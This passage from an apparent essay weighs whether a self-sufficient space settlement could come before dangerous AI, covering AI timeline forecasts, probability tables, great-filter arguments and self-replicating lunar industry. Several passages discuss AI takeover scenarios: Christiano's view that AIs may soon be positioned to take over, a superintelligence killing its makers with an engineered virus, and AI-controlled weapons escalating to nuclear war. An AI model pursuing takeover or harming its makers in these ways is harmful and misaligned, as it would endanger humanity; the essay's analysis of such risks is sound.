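Here $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR put the horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. For an 80% success rate, tasks have to be much shorter, about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6.

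Forecasters care mostly about how fast the horizon is growing. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but in April Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland put it at 4.5. Kokotajlo assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of about a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times as long, so reaching it would take nine doublings. These would take until about spring 2029 at four months each, or mid-2031 at seven months each. Kokotajlo's median was earlier than either date, partly because his group's model allows the doublings to get shorter as AI improves.

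METR's tasks are now too short for the best models. In May 2026, METR said its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a level Mythos Preview had already reached. Forecasters therefore estimate longer horizons from scores on other tests. Naam cites one such estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models, but it assumes that the relationship between those scores and time horizons still holds above 16 hours, where METR cannot reliably check it.

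Forecasters also disagree about which horizon would be long enough. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of this method, the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess would double every five months, and that an automated coder would arrive when uplift reached 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

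How much AI currently speeds up programmers is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, a 4% speed-up from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and the same calculation starting from that figure gives spring 2030. Whether AI makes programmers 4% faster or twice as fast therefore changes the date by only about two years, provided that the exponential trend continues. The forecast is much more sensitive to whether that trend continues.

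### From automated research to faster progress

AI companies now use their own models to do AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the figures call for caution. Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't show how much the research sped up, because AI might have taken over the easiest quarter of the work.

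The best evidence on the speed of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing researchers. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

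The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

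Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify part of the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

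Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each contributes half and only the algorithms improve faster, algorithmic progress has to triple to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises her rough estimate to ten times.

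Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and framing.

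Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's report, which they take to imply that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that pace by November below 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when the trend would lead to a superhuman AI researcher. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives the second half of 2027. Projecting staff reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

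These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The first and third depend on METR's estimate for a single company, and the second relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. Others who accept the report are more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. Without a slowdown, he would still be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

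### The case for later dates

Naam argues that the short forecasts rely on tests that are much tidier than real work. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how often AI completes tasks that their own researchers give it. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and on tasks of about nine minutes at Google. The METR horizons implied by the companies' test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

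Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be only three or four times. That is close to the estimate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that horizons are two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks than on METR's tasks.

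A constant gap wouldn't support a very late date, because even a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which would take less than two years at the current rate. Naam's stronger argument is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Redwood Research saw no rapid growth in the gap. Naam's data come directly from inside a company, but they cover only five months, and OpenAI changed its method during that time. If the internal horizon still lags this far behind in a year, that will be good evidence against the short forecasts.

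Another doubt is whether AI-driven research can sustain its own acceleration. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes three times as much research effort as the last. Progress slows if the improved AI supplies only twice the effort, but if it supplies four times the effort, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that AI-driven research was not yet self-sustaining in this way.

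Anthropic reported in the same month that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace. But by early November it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimate doesn't refute Cunningham and colleagues, however, because a one-off gain from better tools could also double the pace. Most of the speed-up still comes from people using AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, although METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

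Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other inputs, such as experiments, data and staff, could be. If those inputs matter most, progress could slow when budgets stop growing. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

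Before METR's report, forecasters thought a large acceleration in AI progress was fairly unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which they estimated the chance that the pace would triple, fitting progress like that of 2018 to 2024 into two years. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. The 8% estimate is hard to defend now that METR considers a speedup close to threefold possible at Anthropic, though a doubling at one company doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong.

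Slow adoption is the last reason to expect later dates. Companies have to redesign jobs, satisfy regulators and trust a system before they hand work over to it. Electric power stations opened in the 1880s, but electric motors didn't make American factories much more productive until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around them. This argument supports a late date for a transformed economy much better than a late date for AGI.

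### How earlier forecasts fared

AI forecasters have long been wrong in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an expert survey, reported a median date of 2040 to 2050 for machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The AI Impacts surveys used a more demanding definition, and their median date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. The date moved 18 years earlier in about two and a half years, so the latest answers, now nearly two years old, may already be out of date.

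Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also checks his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94% by September 2026.

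Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. The AI researchers who answered the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet fully validated it. In November, *AI #196* by thezvi reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that a computer can check.

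People who predicted rapid change have also made mistakes. Todd reckons that company leaders were a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of very fast progress. In August 2026 they judged that actual progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. They had wrongly expected China to combine its AI projects by mid-2026, but they had underestimated revenue. Second Thoughts, a blog that disputes this grading, pointed out that the group itself had earlier estimated that AI had delivered only 17% of the predicted research speed-up. On METR's figures, that measure is now ahead of the scenario.

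This record counts against confident forecasts that transformative AI is far off, but less than Todd suggests in his headline. Most of the surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and training works best. Redwood Research estimates that AI can handle tasks about 20 times as long when the results are cheap and easy to check. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd accepts that they were right.

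The short forecasts have also been unstable. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029, and by April it was mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, before 2029, and by November he thought one would probably arrive in 2027. A forecast that moves by more than a year in three months could move back, even if new evidence justified the change.

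### Capability comes before transformation

Even if AGI were cheap to run, it could arrive years before a transformed world, because most definitions of AGI leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so AI could meet it before robots could build a house. AI Impacts asks about every task, including physical ones, so its milestone is much closer to transformative AI. But that milestone covers only what machines could do, and the world would change later, as people put them to work.

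For a settlement meant as a hedge against AI, capability dates matter more than economic ones, because AI could become dangerous before it changes the economy. The superhuman AI researcher may be the most important milestone in the table because it could produce much stronger systems within months, before governments or businesses have adjusted to it. Some forecasters also predict when AI could become dangerous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, said in November that AIs might be in a position to take over within six to 12 months, as thezvi reports. He also called for a pause.

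Slow adoption would still give some protection. An AI with no control over factories, laboratories or weapons would find it harder to kill everyone, so the deadline for a hedge could fall some years after AI passes the best experts. A deliberate slowdown could also postpone the deadline. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as technically possible, but companies had already paused some training in 2026.

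A reasonable range for the arrival of AI capable of causing an existential catastrophe runs from 2027 to well beyond 2050, with the middle in the 2030s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also finds that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. The METR report is a reason to give the next few years more weight than those estimates did, but Naam's data are a reason not to treat 2027 as the expected date. The late end also deserves some weight, because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 20% chance that AGI, by its demanding definition, will not arrive this century.

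## How likely is it that settlement comes first?

Dangerous AI will probably arrive before a self-sufficient settlement, but the two ranges of possible dates overlap. A settlement that became self-sufficient in 2070 would be ten years early if dangerous AI arrived in 2080, and 35 years late if it arrived in 2035.

Few forecasters have compared the two dates directly. In April 2025, traders on a play-money prediction market gave a 69% chance that AGI would arrive before anyone walked on Mars, according to *Will we get AGI before 2026?* A settlement on Mars can only become self-sufficient after people have landed there, so these odds imply at most a 31% chance that one would do so before AGI. A better estimate requires combining separate forecasts for the two dates.

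### Adding up the possibilities

For each year in which AI might arrive, multiply the probability of that year by the probability that a settlement already exists, then add up the results:

$$P(S<A)=\sum_t P(A=t)\,F_S(t)$$

Here $A$ is the year AI arrives, $S$ is the year a settlement becomes self-sufficient, and $t$ ranges over the years in which AI could arrive. $P(A=t)$ is the probability that AI arrives in year $t$, $F_S(t)$ is the probability that a settlement becomes self-sufficient before year $t$, and $P(S<A)$ is the probability that settlement comes first. If AI never arrives, any self-sufficient settlement counts as first.

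The examples below assume a 5% chance of a self-sufficient settlement by 2050 and a 40% chance by 2100, with the probability rising steadily within each period. As a rough check, 626 forecasters also gave 40% in November 2025 on a Metaculus question, Pshyeah's *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* (2018), although a "sustainable" presence may be easier to achieve than a self-sufficient one.

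The 5% may be too high. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the population living on Mars in 2050?* (2022) was about three people, with a 75% chance of fewer than 46. Kalshi's traders put the chance of a self-sufficient Mars colony before 2050 higher, at about 16%, according to Octagon AI. But that contract requires only ten people to live there for one year, and few people trade it.

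The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a slow forecast for AI. Its medians can be simplified to a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, a 40% chance between 2050 and 2100, and a 20% chance that it comes later or never.

| When AI arrives | Probability | Average chance that a settlement already exists | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2050 | 40% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 40% | 22.5% | 9% |
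| After 2100, or never | 20% | At least 40% | At least 8% |
| Total | 100% | | At least 18% |

The 2.5% is halfway between 0% and 5%, and the 22.5% is halfway between 5% and 40%. The total is a minimum because a settlement founded after 2100 could still come before transformative AI. If it always did, the last contribution would be 20% and the total 30%.

Nearly all of the 18% comes from cases where AI arrives after 2050. If AI arrives before then, settlement comes first only about one time in 40.

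Under a faster AI forecast, settlement has very little chance of coming first. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035, 15% between 2035 and 2050, and 5% between 2050 and 2100, and that a settlement has a 1% chance by 2035. The chance that settlement comes first is then about 2%, the sum of about 0.4% from the case where AI arrives in the first period, 0.45% from the second and 1.1% from the third. More than half of the total therefore depends on the 5% chance that AI arrives after 2050.

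### What changes the answer

The next table varies the settlement inputs and adds a middle forecast for AI, which gives a 50% chance that it arrives by 2035, 25% from 2035 to 2050, 15% from 2050 to 2100 and 10% later or never. This is closer to the view that dangerous AI will probably arrive in the 2030s. The middle and fast columns use a 1% chance of settlement by 2035, except in the fourth row, where it is zero. The figures for slow and middle AI are minimums.

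| Chance of a self-sufficient settlement | Slow AI | Middle AI | Fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% by 2050, 40% by 2100 | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 16% by 2050, 40% by 2100 | 22% | 11% | 3% |
| 5% by 2050, 60% by 2100 | 26% | 12% | 2% |
| 1% by 2050, 35% by 2100 | 14% | 6% | 1% |
| As in the first row, but self-sufficient for 20 years before AI arrives | 9% | 4% | 0.5% |

The AI forecast matters more than the settlement forecast. Going from slow to fast AI cuts the first row by a factor of nine, while more than tripling the chance of a settlement by 2050 adds only one to four percentage points. With the original settlement inputs, moving ten points of AI probability from before 2050 to the second half of the century adds about two points to the total, and moving them beyond 2100 adds nearly four. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will arrive by 2050 can therefore ignore most of the disagreement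 about when a settlement will be possible.

The last row allows time for the settlement's first children to grow up and for hidden shortages to appear. This requirement roughly halves the chance in the slow and middle forecasts and cuts it by three quarters in the fast one.

The calculation spreads the probability evenly within each period for simplicity. Any settlement before 2050 would probably come in the late 2040s, for example, which would lower the 18% by almost one percentage point. Under the slow forecast, the result is at least 10% however the probability is distributed within the two periods, and at most 26% if settlements founded after 2100 are left out.

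### The two dates are connected

The calculations so far assume that the two dates are independent, so knowing one would not help predict the other. But many of the same things affect both. The general formula replaces $F_S(t)$ with $P(S<t\mid A=t)$, the chance that a settlement already exists given that AI arrives in year $t$.

Wealth and engineering progress speed up both AI and space settlement. A richer world can afford more computing centres and more launches, and better robots would help AI companies and settlers alike. Some companies also work on both. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports that SpaceX's Terafab project is meant to make chips for a terawatt of AI computing capacity a year and send about 80% of that capacity to orbit. If satellites full of AI chips became Starship's main cargo, an AI boom would help pay for the rockets that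 a settlement needs, and an AI slump would hurt settlement too.

A link of this kind lowers the chance that settlement comes first, because it does so mostly when AI is late and settlement is early, and a shared cause makes that combination rarer.

Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one where everything progresses fast and one where everything progresses slowly. In the fast one, AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 95% chance by 2100, while settlement has a 9% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2100. In the slow one, AI's chances are 20% and 65%, and settlement's are 1% and 20%. These average out to the slow AI forecast and the original settlement inputs, but the chance that settlement comes first falls from 18% to 15%. If AI were instead slow whenever settlement was fast, the chance would rise to 21%. In this example, the dependence between AI and settlement affects the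 result, but much less than the date of AI does.

War or economic collapse could delay both a self-sufficient settlement and transformative AI. If a disaster stopped all progress for 30 years and work on each then resumed where it had left off, the order wouldn't change. But the two are vulnerable in different ways. According to a copy of the Metaculus page on Longterm Wiki, forecasters of "weakly general AI" listed factors that could affect its date, including slow power-grid connections, export controls on chips, and a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

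Losing those chip factories would probably hurt AI more than rocketry at first. A wider collapse could set settlement back more than AI, because any settlement that still depended on Earth would die and later settlers would have to start again. AI researchers would lose their computers, but copies of their papers and software could survive in storage.

Even if governments delayed AI by 20 years while space programmes carried on unchanged, transformative AI would probably still come before a self-sufficient settlement. The chance of settlement coming first would rise from 18% to at least 26% under the slow forecast, and from 2% to about 8.5% under the fast one.

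AI that is capable but not yet transformative could speed up settlement, for example by designing equipment and operating machines on Mars. How much this raises the chance that settlement comes first depends mainly on how long that stage lasts. If AI stalled there for 40 years, settlers would have its help and the time to use it. If the stage lasted only five years, there would be about two launch windows to Mars, which is barely enough to land the first useful cargo.

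The engineer Alex Ellery gives a reason to think the stage could be long. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he considers language models an unlikely route to superintelligence because they don't sense or act in the physical world. If he is right, AI would have to handle the physical world well before it became superintelligent, and such AI could also help build a settlement. But AI might not need a body to become dangerous, since research and hacking happen largely on computers.

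### Does AI come first everywhere?

The astronomer Michael Garrett thinks AI typically arrives before a civilisation has spread beyond one planet. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he uses this to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. A "great filter" is a barrier that stops almost all life from becoming a civilisation visible across space.

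Garrett assumes that technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the Galaxy and that each develops AI early in its technical history. AI advances quickly because it depends mostly on data and computing power, while space travel has to overcome the harshness of space as well as limits on energy and materials. He thinks superintelligence could arrive on Earth within a few decades, but a self-sustaining space settlement may take many decades or even centuries. He expects the same order elsewhere, so a civilisation would face dangerous AI while all its members still live on one planet.

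Rival groups might then let AI control their weapons, and its fast decisions could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. A superintelligence might also decide that its makers waste energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus. Settlements on other worlds might have survived such a disaster and learned from it, but they wouldn't exist yet. Garrett concludes that a technical civilisation typically lasts less than 200 years. Humanity would reach that limit in the 2090s, counting from the first radio transmissions in the 1890s.

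He compares this lifetime with the silence of the sky using the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the Galaxy are transmitting radio signals at any one time:

$$N=R_*\,f_p\,n_e\,f_l\,f_i\,f_t\,L$$

$R_*$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ is the fraction with planets, and $n_e$ is the average number of planets suitable for life around each of those stars. The next three terms are the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, and the fraction of those that develop advanced technology. $L$ is the number of years a civilisation transmits. Garrett puts the product of the first three terms at about 0.1 and optimistically uses 0.1 for the product of the next three. This gives $N\approx 0.01L$, so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years means only one or two civilisations are transmitting at once. Radio telescopes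 see so little of the sky at a time that they would probably miss them.

This agreement with the observations is weak evidence for Garrett's explanation, because astronomers would expect silence whether civilisations died young or hardly ever arose. Garrett notes that biologists often prefer values many orders of magnitude smaller for the three biological and technological terms. If the product of those terms were one in a million instead of one in ten, the Galaxy would contain only about one civilisation even if civilisations lasted ten million years.

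An AI filter would also have to stop almost every civilisation. Suppose settlement came first in 2% of civilisations, as in the fast forecast above, and that these survived and kept transmitting for a million years. The average lifetime would be over 20,000 years, and the same equation would give about 200 civilisations transmitting at once. With the rest lasting 100 years each, the average would stay below 200 years only if fewer than one civilisation in 10,000 escaped the filter. Garrett's argument that AI usually comes first may well be right for Earth, but AI coming first in most civilisations would not be enough to explain an empty galaxy.

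### Where are the machines?

Gregory Lewis set out a deeper objection in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), well before Garrett's paper. A superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist afterwards and could spread through space in search of energy and materials. Astronomers should then see its work, unless it had reached Earth, in which case nobody would be here to look. It would replace one civilisation with another, so it wouldn't explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. Lewis took the idea from an aside by Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the great filter.

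Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the same objection to Garrett and argues that he is too pessimistic in expecting every civilisation to misjudge AI. Garrett agrees that machines would be especially suited to space travel, and takes the lack of visible machine civilisations as further evidence for a filter. But nuclear war is the only case in which he describes how the machines themselves might die. If a superintelligence killed its makers and survived, the filter would not explain why we see no machine civilisations.

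One reply is that such machines might spread too fast for anyone to see them coming. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a forum version of Lewis's essay, imagines probes travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light. After crossing the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years, they would arrive only about 100 years after the light from their departure. At 99%, that warning time would be about 1,000 years. Another commenter answers that if this happened often, most young civilisations with empty skies would have lived early in the Galaxy's history, before the machines filled it, so humanity's late arrival would be surprising.

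Hostile AIs might also break down before they spread. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that an AI might have contradictory goals, or goals that stop making sense as it learns more. This could explain some failures, but to resolve the paradox, almost every AI able to defeat a civilisation would have to fail before launching a single lasting probe.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, offers a gentler explanation, in which intelligent species learn to control their fertility and gradually die out. In this account, their machines never become conscious, remain tools and stop working once their makers are gone. But a machine can keep following instructions without being conscious, and its makers could have told it to repair itself and build more probes.

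Ivliev argues that machines would spread through the Galaxy but be hard to notice. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day. At that speed, probes could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, or about 0.1% of its age. They might leave small, inactive objects on the Moon or among the asteroids instead of vast structures around stars.

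The lack of giant structures doesn't rule out machine civilisations, but Ivliev thinks even quiet ones would probably have left something nearby if they were common and old. He concludes that such civilisations probably never arose within reach of the Solar System. He thinks something stops civilisations before they build space industry that AI can run and extend by itself. He guesses humanity might build such industry in 50 to 200 years.

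Garrett (2025) has since suggested another explanation in *Blink and you'll miss it*, which is that advanced civilisations may be common and long-lived but soon stop using technology that humans can detect. He assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming visible from other stars and becoming obsolete, which takes about 20 doublings. If each doubling takes five years, the civilisation is visible for about 100 years. If AI shortens each doubling to one year, it is visible for only about 20 years.

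The 100-year figure is within the range Garrett had earlier attributed to destruction by AI, so the silence could be explained by civilisations dying or by their outgrowing radio. Neither explanation easily accounts for the absence of very large structures, which would stay visible for much longer, and he recommends searching for them.

The visibility objection doesn't show that AI is safe. Lewis points out that intelligent life might be extremely rare and, where it arises, have only a one-in-ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The sky would then look empty because intelligent life is rare, and AI could still be the greatest danger facing Earth.

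## Could AI itself bring settlement forward?

The estimate that a settlement could become self-sufficient between about 2060 and 2150 assumed that AI would help its builders no more than it helps engineers now. More capable AI could shorten the work by designing the equipment, controlling robots that prepare the site before people arrive, and running local mines and workshops that build more robots. If those robots also built robots, the industry would keep doubling in size, and one shipload of machines could eventually replace thousands of shiploads.

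### From design to doubling

Design is the easiest part to hand over to AI because it is done on computers. AI could also direct the people who build the equipment on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold this way before robots replaced human workers. Workers might become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and output might double again as office workers moved to manual jobs. That last gain requires AI that has taken over most office work, so AI that was only good at engineering would raise output less.

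Robots could then prepare a site, and they can manage with much simpler AI on the Moon than on Mars. A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so people on Earth can steer machines there. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, suggest that operators should work with a simulated robot while the real one copies its movements. A signal to Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes one way, so a robot there has to deal with problems such as a dropped bolt on its own.

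The largest gain would come from self-replicating industry, meaning machines that use local material to make most of the parts for more machines like themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic in the mid-twentieth century. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine he imagined, which is surrounded by spare parts. It reads instructions from a tape, picks out the right parts, assembles a copy of itself and then copies the tape for the new machine. Critics had objected that the machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using the tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a pattern to copy.

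His machine finds its parts ready-made, but a factory on the Moon would have to make them from rock. Engineers call this the problem of closure. A system has full closure if it can supply every material, part and assembly technique it needs.

### Two designs for lunar industry

In the summer of 1980, researchers in a NASA-sponsored study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds.). Paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig up more soil, a chemical plant would extract useful elements from it, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) says the finished seed would be 120 metres across and need 1.7 megawatts of power, mostly from a roof of solar cells. If it doubled every year for ten years, it would grow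 a thousandfold and generate about 2 gigawatts.

The one-year doubling time is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team assumed it at the start and then calculated how much power the factory would need. The team also chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much. Its work on materials was more valuable. Earlier studies had assumed that a factory could make at most 90% to 96% of its own materials, but this team aimed for 100% and achieved it on paper by designing the factory to work without the rarer elements. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes landing only 10 tonnes and growing the factory to 100 tonnes before it starts copying itself.

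Metzger and colleagues would start with even less. Their first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It can't copy itself, but it can use poor alloys to build a cruder second generation that weighs two and a half times as much for the same work. Later generations improve on that. The electronics come from Earth at first, but machines on the Moon make 90% of them by the third generation and all of them by the sixth.

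In the slower scenario, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of industry with 60 humanoid robots. In the fastest scenario, 41 tonnes grow into 40,000 tonnes with up to 100,000 robots.

The results differ so much because small changes compound. If the machines have sunlight 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry ends up less than a tenth as large. The fast scenario also assumes that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two, so six generations could take 60 years. Metzger and colleagues propose casting most parts in moulds, which would be quicker. They leave out the cost of developing the machines and paying people to steer them, which would probably be far more than the cost of launching 41 tonnes.

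### How fast could industry double?

The best recent estimates of doubling times are for Earth. In work published by the research institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, once robot factories can build more and better robot factories without human labour. They call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion".

One of their two estimates starts from American manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half the worth of its buildings and machines. If all that output became new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years, and they think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. The other estimate starts from a hypothetical $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. This rises to between one and two years because new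 factories must be built quickly, then falls to about one year with cheap AI labour.

Growth would then speed up as factories gained experience and robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Doubling times might eventually fall to weeks or days, like those of rats and fruit flies. Davidson and Hadshar call the work a rough research note, and in one passage they put the first doubling at a few years instead of one year. They also admit that their calculation of later speeds ignores factories and infrastructure, either of which could slow the growth in robot numbers.

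*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) covers the whole supply chain, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, finds that if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested as much as it could, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. He assumes no new technology, and he expects roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, according to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. But he thinks the economy as a whole would take several years to double for the first time, because it would start with so few robots.

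These estimates transfer poorly to another world. An automated economy on Earth would start with roads, power grids, known ore deposits and all 402 industries. A settlement would have to build everything it needed. A 100-tonne seed divided equally among the 402 industries would allow about 250 kilograms for each, so its designers would have to leave most industries out.

An industrial explosion on Earth might help settlers more by making transport affordable. If Earth's output grew tenfold (between three and four doublings), the roughly $2 trillion needed to launch a Mars city would be as easy to afford as $200 billion is now.

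### A worked example

Suppose a seed of mass $m_0$ lands on Mars and doubles every $d$ years. After $t$ years its mass is

$$m(t)=m_0\,2^{t/d}$$

Growing a 100-tonne seed to the million tonnes Musk estimates for a city is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings. A 10,000-tonne seed would need half as many.

| Doubling time | Years to a million tonnes from 100 tonnes (one landing) | Years from 10,000 tonnes (100 landings) |
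|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 | 7 |
| 2 years | 27 | 13 |
| 5 years | 66 | 33 |

Ships alone could deliver a million tonnes in about 22 years if the fleet doubled in every launch window. A 100-tonne seed would reach that mass sooner only if it doubled about every 20 months or faster. At five years per doubling, it would take three times as long as the ships but avoid nearly 10,000 landings, which may never be funded.

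This example assumes that the seed can make everything. If it can make only 96% of its mass, the upper end of what the older studies assumed, the other 4% must come from Earth. For a million tonnes of industry, that is 40,000 tonnes, or 400 landings of 100 tonnes each. At 90%, it would take 1,000 landings.

Most of these imports would have to arrive near the end of the build-up, because they grow as fast as the industry does. If industry on Mars doubled every year, it would become about four and a half times as large between one launch window and the next. Ships launched in the last window before it reached a million tonnes would have to carry more than three quarters of all the imports, about 310 shiploads. The settlers would have to order these before they knew which parts would run short. Metzger and colleagues found a similar problem on the Moon, where even computer chips would become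 too expensive to keep launching from Earth within a few decades.

Cutting imports to 4% makes a settlement 25 times easier to supply, but it is still a dependent settlement.

### The last few per cent

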